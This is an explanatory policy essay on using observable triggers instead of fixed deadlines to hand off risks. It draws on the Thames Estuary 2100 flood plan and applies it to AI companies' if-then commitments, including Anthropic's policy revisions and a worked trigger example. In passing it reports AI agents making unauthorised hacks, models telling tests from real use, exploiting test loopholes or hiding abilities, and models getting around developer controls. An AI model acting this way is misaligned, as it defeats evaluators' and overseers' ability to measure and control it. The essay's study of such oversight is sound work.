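Quantum computing is the best example of preparing before a date is certain. As with some AI forecasts, the time left can shrink either because machines improve or because researchers find that a less powerful machine would be enough. But a deadline helps most when people already know what they have to finish, and defenders of encryption know which methods are vulnerable and have replacements to install. An agency could not order everyone to adopt an equivalent standard for loss of control over advanced AI by 2030, because none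 exists.

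## Assigning risks by observed events instead of dates

A deadline suits the quantum threat to encryption because people already know what they have to finish. When they don't know what work is needed, or when forecasts keep changing, officials can use a trigger instead. A trigger is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that sets off an action or a handover from one body to another.

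### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a government worries that AI models will help untrained people make biological weapons. It first chooses a measurement, such as how much more often novices complete a harmless laboratory task when a model advises them. It then sets a threshold, perhaps twice the success rate of novices working without the model, and names an institute to test every new frontier model. Finally, it decides what must happen when a model reaches the threshold, such as the developer restricting access, and names the regulator that will then take over from the researchers who have been studying the risk.

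A trigger can fail if any of these parts is missing. If nobody has to run the test, a model may pass the level unnoticed. If no regulator has agreed to take over, passing the level only produces another warning. The two bodies also need a rule for the handover. A sensible rule would keep the first body responsible until the second confirms in writing that it has the evidence, staff and legal power to act.

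### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The method comes from adaptive planning, in which planners prepare several courses of action and choose between them as evidence arrives. A leading example is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods. After floods in 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the improvements around it. Because defences can take that long, planners can't wait until they know how high the sea will be in 2100, but they could waste a lot of money by building for the worst forecast now.

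Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe the steps. Planners choose indicators they can measure, such as the sea level at Southend, near the river's mouth. For each indicator, they find the threshold at which they will need better defences, list possible responses, and estimate how long each would take to plan and build. They then monitor the indicator, project when it will reach the threshold, and count back by the lead time. This gives a decision point, the latest date for committing to the work:

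decision point = today + (threshold − present level) ÷ yearly rise − lead time.

Suppose a wall must be higher once the sea has risen another 20 centimetres, and raising it takes 15 years. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, a 20-centimetre rise takes 56 years, so the decision can wait 41 years. But the highest projection the agency uses, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, averages about 10 millimetres a year. At that rate, the rise takes 20 years, so the decision can wait only five. Ramsbottom and Reeder allow for this uncertainty by making the decision earlier than the best estimate requires.

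Planners can also use the lead time to set a warning level. Over the 15 years of work, the sea would rise 5.4 centimetres at the slower rate and 15 centimetres at the faster one, so they have to start while the sea is still that far below the threshold. A fixed margin gives them less time if the sea starts rising faster. They still need forecasts, but mainly for the years the work will take, and they can correct the forecasts as they go.

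The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people living behind them. It monitors them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). The agency keeps the planned heights of the defences fixed and changes only the dates by which it needs them. In the first full review, it moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

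One threshold is the average number of times the barrier closes each year. Above about 50, maintenance becomes difficult and the barrier less reliable, so the agency plans to raise the upstream walls before the average gets that high. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but in most years it has closed five times or fewer. Because the threshold applies to the average, that one exceptional year did not start decades of building work.

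AI abilities are harder to measure than sea level because an AI test can become too easy within months, whereas a tide gauge gives comparable readings for decades. These abilities can also increase sharply from one model to the next.

### If-then commitments

AI companies use a kind of trigger called an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines it as a commitment to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model's release or development if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

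His main example is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that help. It would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Later that year, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six abilities that might deserve advance commitments.

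People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on when the dangerous ability it covers will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect strong protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing.

Testing is the difficult part of this approach. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon with a model's help, but that would be far too dangerous. Researchers can use a harmless germ instead, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A poor score is good evidence that the model would be a bad adviser, but a high score is weaker evidence that it would be a good one, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin and adding protections when tests show that a model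 is close to having the ability.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's first framework matched levels of ability to sets of safeguards in advance, while Google DeepMind's listed both but left the company to match them case by case.

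Anthropic's framework did not name an outside body that would take over when a threshold was reached. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. But the thresholds did not oblige any government to do anything, and the company found that government action on AI safety remained slow.

### What companies did near their thresholds

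Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic activated its stricter level of protection, ASL-3, that May. It developed filters for users' requests and models' answers to meet its own standard, which is good evidence that the commitment changed what the company did.

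Anthropic found the threshold much less clear than it had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

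That month Anthropic rewrote its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment implied a promise to pause, which Version 3.0 dropped, though Anthropic kept its existing protections.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give two of the company's reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful rivals could take the lead. Because crossing a threshold could put a heavy burden on the company, it also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. They add that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, since a clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not have equivalent ones.

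Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, later threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own safety plan once a model reaches that threshold.

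Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they prefer an honest commitment to one Anthropic would not keep. That is a fair defence of the company's candour, but it doesn't help a government that relied on the original threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors continued (Fortune (2026)). By autumn, Anthropic had nevertheless paused some training after AI agents carried out unauthorised hacks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In the month of the pause, its chief executive argued that AI abilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

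On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff into security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Over 100 technical staff changed roles while smaller-scale research continued, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026).

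Management chose the delay, and no trigger required it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He gave no measurement for deciding whether to extend it.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. This is closer to a trigger, because a specific event starts the wait. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. If a company trained a new model every four months, 14 days would add at most about 12% to each cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add 50–75%. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought even the longer wait was too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves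 itself without human involvement.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei (2026) answers with legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI self-improvement. According to 凤凰网, regulators could block a model's training or release if it reached a set level of ability before its safeguards were ready. This would supply the outside body that company frameworks lack. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied to limit government powers over AI, and a spokesperson replied that its position had changed. OpenAI also called for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

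### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, except for the estimates from METR's review of Anthropic. A government is worried that AI will improve itself faster than people can check the results. It asks an outside assessor to compare how fast the leading company is improving its models with the pace in 2024 and 2025. Officials want protections working before progress reaches nine times that pace.

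They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles every six months. At twice the old pace that figure is 1, and after three doublings it is 8, which means nine times the old pace. They set two triggers:

| | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pace | 2 times the old pace | 5 times the old pace |
| Time left before it reaches 9 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| Body handing over | Foresight team | Technology ministry |
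| Body taking over | Technology ministry | AI regulator |
| Action | Write rules on using new models for AI research and hire inspectors | Stop companies using new models for AI research until an outside assessor has checked them |
| Time needed | 9 months | 3 months |

The ministry needs nine months and has 12 between the triggers, which leaves three to spare. If the doubling time is really four months, it has only eight and finishes a month late. Officials would have to set the first trigger at 1.5 times the old pace to get the 12 months back.

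Measuring also uses up time, because an outside assessor has to examine the company and write a report. If a reading of 2 is three months old when it reaches the ministry, the real pace is already about 2.4 and the second trigger is nine months away, which leaves the ministry no time to spare. The law could set a deadline for each result and treat the trigger as having fired if the deadline is missed, so that a company would gain nothing by keeping assessors out.

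Disputes are likely because the measurement is so uncertain. Across METR's range for Anthropic, for example, the second trigger would be 22 months away at 1.3, 12 months at 2, and six months at 3. The ministry could start drafting and hiring on the highest credible figure, because it can easily stop that work. A second assessor would then have 30 days to examine the full evidence, including anything the company had redacted from the public version. If the assessors still disagreed, the regulator would have to decide by a fixed date.

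Anthropic's real threshold could lead to a similar argument. A doubled pace closely resembles two years of progress in one, but METR compared that pace with 2024 and 2025, not 2018–2024, and its estimate covered well-specified tasks.

### Where triggers can fail

People can only set a trigger for a danger they have thought of. Anthropic had been assessing hacking but had never made it a formal risk category, and it removed the references to hacking when it revised its policy in February 2026. Six weeks later it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The company acted quickly, but it relied on its own judgement, and another company might have judged differently. Governments can add a general trigger for surprises, such as any incident in which a model gets around its developer's controls, but they still need foresight bodies to look for dangers that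 nobody has listed.

Tests can also miss an ability. A model may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so Karnofsky recommends giving skilled testers enough time to get its best performance. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Developers can reduce the danger by acting when they can't rule an ability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. An early warning margin helps if a test slightly underestimates a model, but much less if the model hides the ability, because its score may never reach even the lower level.

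A company that sets its own threshold can loosen it when compliance becomes expensive. A change can also make a threshold stricter. Ramsbottom and Reeder's 2008 version of the Thames plan allowed 70 barrier closures a year, and by 2021 the agency had lowered the limit to 50. But the agency has less to gain from a looser limit than a company racing its rivals does. A reasonable safeguard would be to let companies tighten thresholds freely but require an outside body's approval to loosen them.

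Outside review makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a threshold. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework". Amodei has since invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, which should give them better evidence. These evaluators can report that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but forcing the company to stop would take legal power.

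Finally, a trigger can come too late if officials underestimate how long the response will take. In its 2023 update, the Environment Agency raised the time allowed for planning defence upgrades downstream of the Thames Barrier from five years to between 10 and 15. The deadline for the upgrades stayed at 2040, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, and earlier still to allow for construction. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, so it should rehearse its response and time each step before relying on a margin.

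### Shared ownership, handover officials and scheduled reviews

Some of these problems come from gaps between institutions, which better measurements won't fix. One remedy is to make several bodies responsible for a risk from the start. A foresight team, a ministry and a regulator could all follow the same AI risk, with the lead passing between them as the risk develops. The regulator would then already know the evidence when it took the lead.

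The Thames defences show that shared ownership can work but has drawbacks. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of more than 3,000 walls and embankments, or 39% of their length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In 2021, 97.5% of the defences were in the required condition or better, just below the agency's 98% target and down from 98.6% five years earlier. In much of London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected defence and charge its owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. Partners also complained that their roles were unclear, and the agency had to specify who was responsible for each outcome. Shared ownership of AI risks would take more staff time and would probably need a backup power like the one in the 1879 law for when one body does nothing.

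Another remedy is to make one official responsible for every handover. This official would keep a list of the events that trigger handovers, check that each receiving body was ready, and report any risk that nobody had accepted. The official would need the authority to make a ministry take on a risk it didn't want, which ministers might resist. A mistake by this one person could also affect how many risks are handled.

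There is little evidence for this remedy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its policy, and Britain's risk register gives each risk an owner. Neither job is the same as moving risks between institutions. The complaints on the Thames are a reason to name someone, but they don't show that one official could manage every handover.

Of the three, scheduled reassessment has the best evidence, at least for changing plans. The Thames review moved one major deadline 15 years earlier and another ten years earlier, although nobody can yet know whether this will prevent a flood. Repeating the work takes time and expertise. The agency published its monitoring results in February 2021 and intended to update the plan in 2022, but the update came out in April 2023.

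AI needs much more frequent reviews. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and it revised its policy from version 3.0 in February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. Frequent revision keeps a policy current but makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises still apply. But with a four-month doubling time, both triggers in the worked example would fire within eight months of each other, so a ministry that checked once a year might not learn of the first until after the second.
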